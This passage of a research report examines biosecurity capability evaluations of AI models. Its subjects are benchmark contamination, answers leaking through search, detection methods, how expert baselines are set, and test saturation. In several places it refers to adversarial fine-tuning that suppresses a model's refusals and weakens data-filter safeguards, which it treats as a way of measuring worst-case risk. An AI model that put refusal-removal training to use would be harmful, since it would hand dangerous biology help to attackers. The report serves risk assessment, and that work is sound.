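| Deep Research browsing tasks | Any test with a browser | Practice at finding answers online |

None of the scored tests is on the list, so there is no sign that OpenAI fine-tuned the model on the questions it later used for scoring. The questions could still have been in the main training text, which the model was trained on earlier. According to OpenAI, gpt-oss's knowledge ends in June 2024, and FutureHouse published LAB-Bench that July. The main training text therefore probably did not contain the ProtocolQA questions, although it could have contained the published protocols behind them. WMDP came out early enough that its questions could have been in the text, unless OpenAI's filter removed them.

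Questions written by the same people can share patterns that a model learns to exploit. If one cookery teacher writes all the faulty recipes and nearly always puts the fault in a heating or cooling step, a student who has practised on her recipes will check the temperatures first and often be right, without knowing much about cooking. Training on the same task format can also teach a model how to answer, for example by naming one definite fault rather than listing several possibilities. This helps more on a strictly marked test than in a laboratory.

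The synthetic protocol errors most closely resemble a scored test, ProtocolQA. Wallace and colleagues do not say whether they excluded ProtocolQA's source protocols from this set. If they did not, gpt-oss may have been trained on correct versions of some of the procedures it later had to fix.

OpenAI separated training from scoring more explicitly in its cybersecurity experiment. The researchers trained the model on 264 challenges and kept professional-level challenges for the final test. They decided when to stop training using another public set, after removing challenges that overlapped with their other sets. They left out the fine-tuned model's scores on the high-school and collegiate challenges because the model had trained on them. In biology, they likewise reported no scores on the public benchmarks used for training, but they describe no separate set for deciding when to stop. They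 tracked scores on at least one of the final tests during training. If they also used those scores to choose the final version, the choice would have favoured versions that happened to do well on that test.

### When a gain is real

A real attacker could collect the same public benchmarks and generate similar faulty protocols. A gain from such training is informative if it carries over to problems unlike those in the training data. For example, a model trained on failed batches of yoghurt, cheese and bread has learned something useful to a brewer if it can then work out why a batch of beer failed. But if it has learned only that the answer is usually temperature, the gain will disappear when the cause is a dirty jar.

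The training data alone can't show whether the model improved at the underlying skill or just learned the habits of the test. OpenAI's model card describes the aim of the specialist training as "maximizing capabilities relevant to Preparedness benchmarks", which could mean improving either the skill or the score. The overlap with the test doesn't seem to have helped much on ProtocolQA, since the model still scored below the experts' median after the extra training.

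The low score may also reflect the quality of the synthetic errors, which OpenAI's o3 wrote, whereas people chose the errors in ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench. A language model asked to spoil a protocol may make changes that are too obvious or that would not spoil the experiment. Training on such examples might add little, and an attacker with several hundred errors written by experienced scientists might get better results from the same model. The low score is good evidence that this dataset did not bring gpt-oss up to expert level, but weaker evidence that no dataset could.

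### How much a few leaked questions can add

Suppose a model can solve 40% of new problems like those in ProtocolQA, but 20 of the benchmark's 108 questions have leaked into its training data and it answers 90% of those correctly.

- On the 20 leaked questions, it gets 18 right.
- On the other 88, it gets about 35 right.
- In total, it gets about 53 right out of 108, or 49%.

The model's accuracy on new questions is below the experts' median of 42%, but its overall score is well above that median. If a is the model's accuracy on new questions, b its accuracy on leaked ones and f the leaked share of the test, the expected score is a + f(b − a). Here f is 0.185 and b − a is 50 points, so the leak adds about nine points to the score.

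With the same accuracies, five leaked questions would be enough to raise the model's score above the median, and 31 would be enough to raise it above the higher expert mark of 54%. The nine points added by 20 leaked questions are about equal to the test's margin of error, so nobody could detect the leak from the total score alone. A tester who knew which questions had leaked would see it at once, because the model would score 90% on those questions and 40% on the rest.

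### Which way the error runs

Leaked questions normally raise a score. If a model falls below a threshold even with them, it would probably score lower on clean questions, so contamination strengthens a "below threshold" finding. This applies to gpt-oss on ProtocolQA, though a better-equipped attacker might get better performance from the model.

If contamination raises a harmless model's score above a threshold, the developer may withhold or restrict the model unnecessarily.

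When models are compared, an inflated score for gpt-oss makes its lead over other open models look larger than it is. This again overstates the risk added by its release, so the finding that the added risk is small still holds. But gpt-oss looks like less of an advance than it is if a rival's score is inflated. Outsiders cannot rule that out, because developers of open-weight models seldom publish their training data and ProtocolQA had been public for most of a year when DeepSeek released R1-0528. Kimi K2's strong result on the Gryphon multiple-choice questions is less doubtful because those questions are unpublished.

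Fine-tuning data that resembles the test can also make a safeguard look weaker than it is, which might lead a developer to abandon a useful protection. The *Deep Ignorance* experiment would have underestimated its data filter if part of the attacked models' recovery came from test technique rather than biology.

Contamination present before fine-tuning can also hide a real gain. A model that has memorised some of the answers has little room to improve on those questions, so specialist training will seem to add less than it does.

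### What controlled experiments have measured

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* that removing exact copies of test questions from the training data is not enough. They studied semantic duplicates, training examples that look different from a test question but can teach a model to solve it. An example would be a yoghurt question rewritten to be about kefir, with the same missing cooling step. They call training on such examples soft contamination.

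Spiesberger and colleagues searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3. They found semantic duplicates of every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and of 76% of the problems in a harder programming test. The Olmo team had already removed the overlaps that its filters could detect. When the researchers tried the standard filters on the duplicates, no single method removed more than 6.5% of them.

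They also fine-tuned Olmo 3 on copies or reworded versions of half the questions in a benchmark, then tested it on both halves and on a related test. MuSR contains reasoning puzzles written as stories, and ZebraLogic contains logic puzzles. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The ZebraLogic results are for the mildest rewording.

| Training material | Score before | Half used in training | Other half | Related test, before and after |
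|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 28.3 → 27.7 |
| MuSR, reworded (most distant version) | 66.0 | 87.5 | 87.9 | 28.3 → 29.8 |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 50.1 → 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic, reworded | 36.9 | 39.2 | 36.2 | 50.1 → 49.3 |
| MBPP, exact copies | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.3 → 49.2 |
| MBPP, reworded | 46.4 | 55.1 | 53.6 | 55.3 → 67.0 |

The "other half" column is closest to OpenAI's situation, because the model had been trained on the task but not on those questions. Gains in that column ranged from 0 to 22 points, so a tester can't correct for this kind of overlap by subtracting a standard amount.

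The gain on MuSR did not carry over to the related test, a pattern the researchers call shallow generalization. However, Olmo 3 scored close to chance on that test throughout and might have improved without a visible change in its score, which weakens the evidence. Training on the reworded MBPP exercises raised the score on a different programming test by 12 points, so the model had learned something more general. It would have been wrong to dismiss that gain as contamination just because the training material resembled the test.

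Training the model on the non-duplicate texts most similar to MuSR hardly changed its accuracy, so resemblance in subject alone had little effect. By analogy, general biology papers in OpenAI's fine-tuning data would be less of a concern than thousands of protocol-repair exercises.

In a more realistic experiment, 5% of the 10,000 training examples were MuSR questions from one half of the test, each reworded in four ways. Three models with seven to nine billion parameters then scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half than models trained without these duplicates. For Olmo 3, part of the difference was because the model trained on clean data got worse.

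The effect of including test questions in the training data can also depend on the training method. Spiesberger and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce worked answers, whereas OpenAI used reinforcement learning for gpt-oss. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods on six mathematics and science tests, training models with and without half of each test's questions. After supervised fine-tuning on worked answers from a stronger model, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 47.2% with the test questions and 38.4% without them. After brief reinforcement learning, it averaged 39.7% with them and 40.5% without, which was not a significant difference. Llama 3.1 8B scored about two points higher when its reinforcement learning included the test questions.

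This is mildly reassuring about gpt-oss, but the reinforcement learning in that study was short and the models were much smaller than gpt-oss-120b. Neither study tested laboratory skill, so their results show what can happen but not how much the fine-tuned gpt-oss gained.

### Answers found during the test

A model with a browser may find the answers while taking the test. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds of leak in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*. The search results may point to pages about the benchmark, a page may contain the question or the passage it was based on, or a page may contain both the question and its answer. They gave mostly medical questions to research agents, which search the web repeatedly before answering.

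On MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, the agent that the researchers studied most closely found explicit answers to almost a quarter of the questions and got nearly all of those right. The researchers estimated the score inflation at up to four points, with the largest effect on 149 questions from the biology and chemistry parts of Humanity's Last Exam. Only three of those questions had explicitly leaked answers, which could account for two points at most. The rest of the estimate seems to depend on the assumption that questions with suspicious search results were as hard as the others.

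A high leak rate does not always mean a large gain. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from another medical exam set. But it scored 99% with web search and 97% without, because the underlying model could already answer most of the questions.

OpenAI's list of blocked websites covers only the sources its testers thought of. The researchers took particular care with the list for the cybersecurity experiment. They had o3 search repeatedly for sites with solutions until they thought the list was complete, and they also blocked any page containing a challenge's name or its flag, the string that proves the challenge has been solved. They saw no cheating. A flag is easy to search for because it is unique, but the answer to a protocol question may be an ordinary phrase such as "let the milk cool", which appears on thousands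 of harmless pages.

Blocking is also difficult for ProtocolQA because the original protocol can reveal the answer. Blocking protocols.io removes the most obvious source, but a journal or a laboratory's own website may have a copy.

Reviewing the browsing logs, as OpenAI did, can catch some of what a block list misses. *Agent2World* (2025), for example, checked whether retrieved pages shared any run of ten words or symbols with the reference answer, and found none in 50 cases from two benchmarks. This method suits long answers such as computer code, but a protocol answer may be shorter than ten words, and a page may word it differently.

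Web addresses alone don't reliably show whether search results leaked answers. On two of the six medical tests, the agent did worse on questions where the search results contained suspicious addresses, perhaps because those questions were harder. Wang, Zhang and colleagues instead had a language model read the retrieved text. Checked against human labels on one test, the model found 83% of the leaks and raised no false alarms.

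One recommendation is to run every agent in a sandbox (a closed collection of documents with the test material removed) and publish the full record of each search. A sandbox makes comparisons fairer but can underestimate what an attacker could do with the whole web. It can also still contain the answers. An agent called Valyu, which appears to search curated sources such as the biomedical index PubMed, had no leaks on the 100 exam questions, but its leak rate was 78% on a test built from PubMed articles.

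### Looking for traces in the model

A developer cannot detect contamination from the usual training metrics. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that the training error falls and the benchmark score rises, just as they would if the model were really improving.

Many detection methods look for signs that a model was trained on a text. One common sign is unusually low perplexity, meaning that the model can easily predict each successive word. Supervised fine-tuning tends to lower perplexity because it directly raises the probability of the training answers. Reinforcement learning rewards successful attempts, which doesn't necessarily make any particular wording more likely. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that existing methods performed close to chance when a model was trained on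 the test questions only during reinforcement learning.

Later reinforcement learning can also make earlier contamination harder to detect. Wang, Li and colleagues measured how often a detector would rank a question used in training above one the model had never seen, where guessing would score 50%. Several simple methods reached about 73% after contaminated supervised fine-tuning, and a stronger method reached 89%. All did worse after brief reinforcement learning, but the inflated benchmark scores largely remained. Even when that later training used only clean data, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 45.6%, five points more than the version that had never seen the test questions.

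Newer methods look for other signs of contamination. Tao and colleagues ask a model to solve a problem twice, the second time in a different way, and compare how uncertain it is at each word of the two answers. If the pattern barely changes, the model may be stuck on an approach that training rewarded. *LaRA* (Gwak, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) examines the signals passing through a model's layers. It reports that a contaminated model's signals respond more strongly to small changes in the input, and that this and related measures detect contamination better than methods that use only the output.

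OpenAI hardly needs such detection methods for its own fine-tuning data, because it can compare the training examples with the test questions directly. The methods would be more useful for checking rival models such as DeepSeek R1-0528, whose weights are public but whose training data are not. The rivals' reasoning models were also trained with reinforcement learning, which weakens the older detectors. The new methods were developed on reasoning models, but mostly with mathematics and logic problems, so finding no contamination on a biology test would not yet be strong evidence that there was none.

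### New questions and new topics

Keeping test questions unpublished is the most direct way to prevent leaks through the web or public training data. OpenAI calls the Gryphon multiple-choice set "uncontaminated" for this reason, but the set could still overlap with OpenAI's own training data, because Gryphon also helped make one of the training sets and OpenAI holds both. TroubleshootingBench's unpublished protocols avoid the shared sources, but gpt-oss had still been trained on the same general task.

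*Evaluation Blindness* recommends using withheld variants of test questions, or new questions written after the training data are complete. Writing new questions is safer because the training data cannot include them. But it takes experts' time, and the questions may leak into the next model's training data.

Rewriting existing questions takes less work than writing new ones. A model that does much worse on reworded versions of equal difficulty has probably memorised the originals. Equal scores are harder to interpret. On MuSR, training on reworded questions helped almost as much as training on exact copies, so a model trained on the originals might also do well on rewritten ones without any broader skill. OpenAI's short-answer version of ProtocolQA removes the answer options but keeps the protocols and faults, so a model that remembers the right repair can still give it. Rewriting a laboratory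 question can also change its answer, so an expert has to check each new version.

Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting a control benchmark, a related test on which the model is well above guessing. For gpt-oss, one could compare how much the specialist training raised scores on ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench beyond anti-refusal training alone, with the same browser throughout. A gain on ProtocolQA alone would suggest that the model had learned the test or become better at recalling published protocols. A gain on both would be more convincing, but the two tests share a task format, so a third test with a different format, such as SecureBio's multiple-response questions, would help.

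Another approach is to leave a whole topic out of the training data and test the model on it. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) did this in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* with Evo 2, a genetic-sequence model whose developers had left certain viruses out of its original training. They fine-tuned it on some of the excluded material, held back either one species or one genus (a broader group of related species), and then measured perplexity on the held-back group.

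The model quickly learned to predict sequences from a held-out species, reaching about the same perplexity as on harmless sequences from its original training. It did much less well on the two held-out genera. Perplexity fell by about a fifth for one but stayed above the level for harmless sequences, and it did not fall significantly for the other even after much longer training. Species within a genus are often very similar, so holding out a single species was not a very demanding test, and used alone it would have made the training appear to generalize widely.

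To keep the groups separate, Wei and colleagues removed sequences with no genus label from one dataset, since some could have belonged to the genus they were holding back. They tested only one model in this way. Lower perplexity on a virus's sequences also does not mean a model can do something useful or harmful with them.

The same design could work for language models. A tester could train a model on protocols from eight of BioLP-Bench's 11 laboratory techniques and score it on the other three. If the three closely resembled the eight, a good score would show only that the model could handle slight variations. Choosing three that use different materials and fail in different ways would better indicate how far an attacker's training would carry over to a problem the attacker had not prepared for.

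## How expert baselines are set

OpenAI reported that the fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b fell short of experts on ProtocolQA, a comparison it could make only because 19 scientists had taken the same test. The result depends on the experts' scores as much as on the model's, and testers differ in whom they recruit, which questions they assign and how they combine the experts' scores into one number.

### Who the experts were

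The details below come from OpenAI's gpt-oss model card, the paper by Wallace and colleagues, SecureBio's account of the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) and Meta's report on Code World Model.

| Test | Experts | Questions they answered | Yardstick |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA, short-answer | 19 scientists with doctorates and over a year of laboratory work | From the set of 108 | Median 42%, upper mark 54% |
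| TroubleshootingBench | 12 biologists with doctorates and at least a year of laboratory work | One on each of 52 protocols | 80th percentile, 36.4% |
| Gryphon multiple-choice | Biologists with doctorates and at least a year of laboratory work, number not given | From the set of 60 | 80th percentile 63%, consensus 80% |
| Gryphon long-form | No description | Not stated | About 20% |
| VCT | Virologists, number not given | Questions in their own specialty | Average 22.1% |
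| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Biologists, number not given | Questions in their own specialty | Median 33% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Specialists, number not given | Not stated | 31% |

A doctorate and a year of lab work is a broad definition of an expert. The 12 people who took TroubleshootingBench came from virology, genetics, microbiology or protein engineering, and neither OpenAI document mentions matching them to questions. OpenAI's 36.4% baseline may therefore partly reflect people working outside their field, such as a protein engineer explaining why a virology experiment failed. For the VCT, SecureBio gave each virologist questions about methods they had named as a strength, while the models had to answer every question. The VCT's 22.1% baseline therefore describes virologists working in their own specialties, who would presumably have scored lower on the whole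 test.

The main guidance on reporting such baselines is *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for biology and chemistry tests. It warns that "expert" can be interpreted in many ways and asks developers to state how many people took part, what qualified them and how the developer recruited them, including anything likely to bias the sample, such as drawing everyone from one research group. OpenAI reports participants' qualifications for three of its four main tests and the number of participants for two, but doesn't say how it recruited them. SecureBio recruited many of the participants in its VCT project at a virology conference and others by email.

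### Median, percentile or consensus

The median is the middle expert score, so half of the experts did better. About a fifth scored above the 80th percentile. The consensus score is what the experts would get as a group if they voted on each question.

In OpenAI's August 2025 comparison on the Gryphon multiple-choice set, whether the models beat the experts depended on the baseline. The 80th percentile of individual experts was 38 correct answers out of 60, and the expert consensus was 48. Every model scored between the two. OpenAI reported both comparisons, but a developer could have made the same models look alarming or reassuring by reporting only one.

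The lower baseline seems closer to the concern behind the test. A novice who could consult one strong specialist would already have help that most novices lack, and few could consult a whole panel. Another drawback of consensus scores is that they tend to rise with the size of the panel. If each expert has a 50% chance of picking the right one of four options, and wrong choices are spread evenly over the other three, a vote among three experts is right 58% of the time and a vote among five 67%, with ties broken at random. Real experts share some misconceptions, so the gain levels off sooner. Still, recruiting more experts could raise the baseline without anyone knowing more biology, and OpenAI doesn't say how many people contributed to the 80% figure.

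OpenAI's two documents also label ProtocolQA's upper mark of 54% differently, one as a consensus and the other as an 80th percentile. Outside reviewers recommended, among other things, that OpenAI specify who the experts were and how it had calculated their baselines. OpenAI lists this among the changes it made, but the discrepancy remains. The 80th percentile is more likely to be correct, because ProtocolQA's answers are free text and a most common answer is hard to define when everyone words the fix differently.

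The label on the 54% figure made no difference for gpt-oss, because every model in the comparison also scored below the median of 42%. It could matter for a stronger model such as GPT-6 Astra, which scored between 41.4% and 45.4%. If 54% is the consensus score, the 80th percentile could be much lower, and GPT-6 Astra might reach it.

SecureBio also compares a model's VCT results with those of each virologist on the questions that virologist answered, then reports the share of virologists the model beat. OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 37.6% on the whole test, beat 81%, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 33.6%, beat 75%. If these are simple shares of one group, the group had at least 16 virologists, because a figure of 94% isn't possible with fewer.

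An 80th-percentile baseline for the VCT would therefore be near 37%, far above the average of 22.1%. The released gpt-oss-120b scored 40.7% in Meta's evaluation, roughly level with a strong expert. The other three models in Meta's comparison would fall below the 80th percentile. These comparisons are approximate because Meta left out the questions with images. Choosing between the average and the median matters much less here. In its December 2026 report, SecureBio refers to median baselines and sets the expert baseline at 21.6%.

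SecureBio's method has the advantage of testing the model and the expert on identical questions, but it is less reliable when an expert has answered only a few. On World-Class Biology, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 outperformed every specialist except one, who had answered just two questions. SecureBio still put the model in the 100th percentile, which is sensible because two answers are little evidence of anyone's ability.

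### How firm the numbers are

Every expert score depends partly on which questions were chosen. The margin of about 13 points on TroubleshootingBench, 1.96 × √(0.364 × 0.636 / 52), applies to people as well as models. A biologist who would solve 36.4% of such problems in the long run could score anywhere from 23% to 49% on this set. Some of this error cancels when a model answers the same 52 questions, because an unusually hard set lowers both scores, but it does not cancel when someone uses 36.4% as the baseline for a different set.

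The choice of people adds a separate error, since 12 is a small group for estimating an upper percentile. The 80th percentile of 12 scores, as usually calculated, lies four-fifths of the way from the fourth-highest score to the third-highest. If one of the three best performers had dropped out, OpenAI's threshold would have fallen to the fourth-highest score.

Even if the 12 were a random sample of qualified biologists, there would be a 7% chance (0.8¹²) that all of them scored below the true 80th percentile for such biologists. The range from the lowest score to the highest would then contain that percentile only 93% of the time. Twelve people are therefore too few to calculate an ordinary 95% confidence interval for it without further assumptions about how the scores are distributed.

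Chance also tends to raise an upper percentile. If 12 equally able experts would each get 30% right in the long run, their scores on 52 questions would still differ by chance, and the 80th percentile would average nearly 35%. A short test therefore sets the baseline slightly higher than the experts' ability warrants, which makes a model look further from reaching it.

Nobody could score exactly 36.4% on the full set of 52 questions, since 18 right answers make 34.6% and 19 make 36.5%. The usual interpolation between two possible scores doesn't produce 36.4% either. Some experts may have skipped questions, or OpenAI may have calculated the percentile in another way. OpenAI gives neither the individual scores nor the median, so readers can't tell whether the fine-tuned gpt-oss, which fell short of the 80th percentile, did better than a typical expert.

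Meta prints the expert baselines for SecureBio's tests with a margin of ±0.0, probably because it had only a single figure for each. Its own models' scores have margins of six to nine points. Code World Model scored 32.7% on the molecular biology test, close to the experts' 33.0%, but the experts' figure also has a margin, and readers can't work out its size from the report. McCaslin and colleagues ask testers to report uncertainty for people as well as models, and ideally to calculate beforehand how many people they need to detect a difference of a given size.

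### Time, internet access and pay

People, like models, can score below their ability if testers give them too little time, too few tools or no reason to try. McCaslin and colleagues point out that this makes the baseline too low and so overstates the risk from a model. They ask developers to report the time allowed and the resources available. To get full marks, developers must also report how they motivated the participants and how long a typical question took.

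OpenAI's two documents on the gpt-oss tests don't say whether the experts could go online, whether they could ask a chatbot or what they earned. The fine-tuned model had a web browser, so if the experts worked from memory, the comparison favoured the model. That would weaken the result on the long-form Gryphon questions, where the model beat the experts. It would not undermine OpenAI's finding on ProtocolQA, where the model scored below the experts, because a fairer test would probably have widened the gap.

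Such gaps are common. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 reports on benchmarks for models that interpret images. Of the 49 with human baselines, only one states a time limit. In biology, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) checked three developers' spring 2025 reports against the STREAM standard. OpenAI's o3 report met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for ProtocolQA at least in part, and 8 of 22 for the long-form questions.

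*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave experts 15 to 30 minutes for each multiple-response question and let them use any resource except language models and colleagues. At that pace, all 322 questions of the VCT would take one person 80 to 161 hours, which helps explain why testers give experts only part of a test. Excluding colleagues makes the conditions less like ordinary laboratory work, where asking for advice is normal.

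For *ABC-Bench*, Liu and colleagues gave participants up to five hours per task and paid them $200 for each one they finished. They forbade help from AI and enforced the rule with screenshots of the participants' work and comparisons with AI-generated answers. Without such checks, an expert could secretly use a strong model and raise the baseline. But the flat fee rewards speed, since it amounts to $40 an hour for someone who uses all five hours and $100 an hour for someone who stops after two. The sample wording that McCaslin and colleagues offer developers instead describes an hourly rate with bonuses for high scores, which gives people a reason to keep working on a hard problem.

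*Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026) tests how well AI agents use protein-design software. Its human baseline comes from 11 paid researchers, seven of whom had the preferred hands-on experience. The three baseline tasks had time limits of one, four and two hours, and the researchers received essentially the same instructions as the models. Afterwards they rated the difficulty and the time pressure, which can help a reader judge whether a low human score reflects a hard task or too little time.

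The answer format has to match as well. According to Reed and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 report used a version of an early virology set with one correct option per question, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%. On the later multiple-response version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The format change probably also explains much of the gap between the human averages of 40% on OpenAI's older virology set and 22% on the VCT, although the questions differ somewhat.

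Reed and colleagues added expert scores to Google's results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google had published without any. The model scored higher than the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the others. But Reed and colleagues point out that the model's virology score came from the easier single-answer format, while the experts' score came from the harder one.

### Specialists as a yardstick for help to novices

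OpenAI's High threshold concerns "meaningful counterfactual uplift to novice actors". Counterfactual uplift is the novice's chance of success with the model minus the chance without it, so an expert's test score is not part of the calculation.

There are still good reasons to test specialists. If the worry is that a model could replace an experienced colleague, it makes sense to compare its answers with a specialist's. An expert score also stays fixed as models improve, whereas comparing models only with one another can hide a gradual rise in capability, as McCaslin and colleagues also warn. Novices' scores would be a poor baseline on the VCT because its web-search filter should keep them low, so a model could beat them without being very useful.

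A model can help a beginner without matching an expert. Suppose a novice solves 5% of laboratory problems alone and 25% with a model's advice, while experts solve 40%. The novice succeeds five times as often with the advice, even though the model may well score below the experts. Reed and colleagues describe performance below the expert level as a natural threshold for ruling out risk. That is reasonable for a model that scores close to zero. Applying the threshold to a model that falls a few points short, as one near 50% on ProtocolQA would, means assuming that advice slightly worse than an expert's is of little use to someone who has no expert to ask.

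Outscoring experts does not prove that a model gives novices uplift. A written test leaves out the back-and-forth through which a specialist would help a novice, and only trials with novices can measure how well they use a model's advice. But each VCT expert answered questions from only one area, so a model that outscores specialists in many areas offers broader knowledge than any single colleague.

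An expert score is more useful as a warning line than as a safety limit. McCaslin and colleagues mention another way to set a threshold, which is to ask biosecurity specialists what model score would worry them instead of measuring the specialists' own scores. In their invented example, eight specialists agree after three rounds that a score of 45% to 65% would be moderately concerning and anything higher would be very concerning. This method addresses the danger directly, and the panel could take novices into account. However, it replaces a measurement with a judgement, and the specialists would need some evidence of how much a model with a given score helps a beginner.

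## What a score means once models pass the experts

In Reflection AI's November 2026 comparison, all 13 open-weight models, none of them adversarially fine-tuned, outscored the experts on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) and the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT). An expert baseline that every model passes can't distinguish a new release from an old one. People often call such a test saturated, which can mean that models score above the experts, that they score near the maximum, or that the leading models score too close together to tell apart.

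| Test | Recent score | Expert score | Above the experts | Near the maximum | Leaders too close to separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | About 61% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | About 22% | Yes | No | Nearly |
| HPCT, open models only | 61% (Beam) | 31% | Yes | No | Yes |
| DNA-design task from *ABC-Bench*, open models only | 100% (three models) | 33%, with partial credit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
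| ProtocolQA, short-answer | 41.4% (GPT-6 Astra) | 42% (median) | No | No | Unclear |

### How much room the VCT has left

GPT-6.2 Astra scored nearly three times as high as the virologists on the VCT but still got about 39% of the questions wrong. If each question contains five independent statements, as assumed earlier, its 61% score corresponds to judging about 91% of statements correctly.

Scores can probably rise by less than 39 points, because exact marking magnifies mistakes in the answer key. If the key were wrong about one statement in 25, a model that judged all five statements in every question correctly would match the key on only about 82% of questions (0.96⁵), so a score of 80% would be close to the maximum.

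Scores on SecureBio's tests have also stopped rising together. SecureBio found GPT-6.2 Astra about three points better than GPT-6 Astra on the VCT and slightly better on the HPCT, but worse on the MBCT and World-Class Biology (WCB). On WCB, SecureBio measured 56.2% for GPT-5.2, 57.2% for GPT-5.4 and 53.2% for GPT-5.5, excluding refusals. The scores may be approaching a practical maximum, or OpenAI may have put its effort into other skills. SecureBio intends its public dashboard to detect saturation, but scores would level off in either case. Telling the two apart would require examining the questions that every strong model gets wrong.

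### Reading a fine-tuned model's score

On SecureBio's tests, gpt-oss-120b scored above the experts even before adversarial fine-tuning. So if a developer fine-tunes a current open model and reports that it beats the experts, that result is almost no evidence of what the fine-tuning did. The change from the released model's score, measured under the same conditions, is the informative figure.

The gain from fine-tuning shrinks as the starting score approaches the maximum. Suppose fine-tuning corrects a quarter of a model's mistakes. A model that starts at 40% rises to 55%, one that starts at 86% (gpt-oss-120b's score on WMDP-Bio) rises to 89.5%, and one that starts at 96% rises to 97%. On a test of 100 questions, the last gain is a single question, which a tester could easily dismiss as chance.

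A benchmark can't show a gain for a model that already has the maximum score. Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling passed on every attempt that Reflection AI scored on the DNA-design task, as did GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. A version of Inkling with its refusals suppressed could at best have matched the released model's score.

Rankings are unreliable when scores are this close. Reflection AI ran the 100 HPCT questions three times, so each model made 300 attempts. Beam came first with 61%, which works out to 183 correct answers, one more than GLM-5.2 (60.7%) and three more than Kimi K3, Qwen 3.8 Max and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (60% each). Repeating the same questions also does little to show how the models would do on different ones.

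Bunched scores bias assessments of marginal risk, because a test that cannot separate models will make almost any new release look no more dangerous than existing ones, even if it is more dangerous in a way the test misses. Reflection AI concluded that Beam's contribution to biological-weapons capability was immaterial compared with existing open models. The HPCT tie is weak support for that conclusion, since Kimi K3 led Beam by about 11 points on the MBCT and 10 on WCB, so the two models probably differ in biology. The conclusion is still reasonable, because Beam scored lower on both of those tests. If a model tied with its rivals on every test, its developer would need some evidence that the tests could have revealed a lead.

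Comparing a fine-tuned model with the original model on each question recovers some of the lost information. Suppose the score on 100 questions rises from 60 to 70. If the model gained ten correct answers and lost none, chance is an unlikely explanation. If it gained 25 and lost 15, the evidence of a real improvement is much weaker, although the totals are the same.

### Open and closed models side by side

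The figures below compare Reflection AI's scores for released open models with SecureBio's scores for GPT-5.5, a closed OpenAI model tested in April 2026. All scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | Experts | GPT-5.5 (closed) | Kimi K3 (open) | Best other open model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | About 22 | 52.0, full test | 50.5, text-only VCT-v2 | 56.4, GLM-5.2, text-only VCT-v2 |
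| HPCT | 31 | 64.7 | 60.0 | 61.0, Beam |
| MBCT | 33 | 56.2 | 59.3 | 59.0, Qwen 3.8 Max |
| WCB | 14 | 53.2 | 47.9 | 43.4, Qwen 3.8 Max |

The VCT row is the least reliable, because GPT-5.5 also had to answer questions that included images. The two organisations treated refusals differently, but this matters little for GPT-5.5, which refused 4.9% of WCB questions and almost none on the other tests.

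GPT-5.5 outscored every specialist on the VCT, HPCT and MBCT, so its ranking against people has also reached the maximum. SecureBio noted that only one earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had beaten all the virologists on the VCT. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about nine points higher than GPT-5.5, but its percentile among those virologists could not be any higher than GPT-5.5's.

The open models lag on some benchmarks but not others. Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max scored about three points above GPT-5.5 on the MBCT, which covers common laboratory methods, but clearly below it on WCB, which covers rarer knowledge. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Beam at 52% on the text-only VCT-v2 but scored 38.2% on WCB, about 15 points below GPT-5.5.

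### How far open models lag

Most estimates of the gap between open and closed models concern general ability. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, on which the best open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. The gap on the index was eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart, so the four-month figure may understate the gap. The newsletter *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* also says that Epoch's figure uses a generous definition of catching up.

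The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, estimated longer lags. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. It had previously put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, according to Signal and Syntax's *NIST says DeepSeek V4 Pro trails the frontier by about eight months* (2026).

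The AI Security Institute found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that leading open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months in cybersecurity, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months in October 2026.

How far open models appear to lag the frontier depends as much on the benchmarks chosen as on the subject. *How far behind are open models?* finds, across 17 benchmarks, a lag of four to six months on public ones and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers of open models may have trained on the public questions or tuned their models to do well on them. If the same happens in biology, ProtocolQA and WMDP would make open models look closer to the frontier than SecureBio's unpublished tests do.

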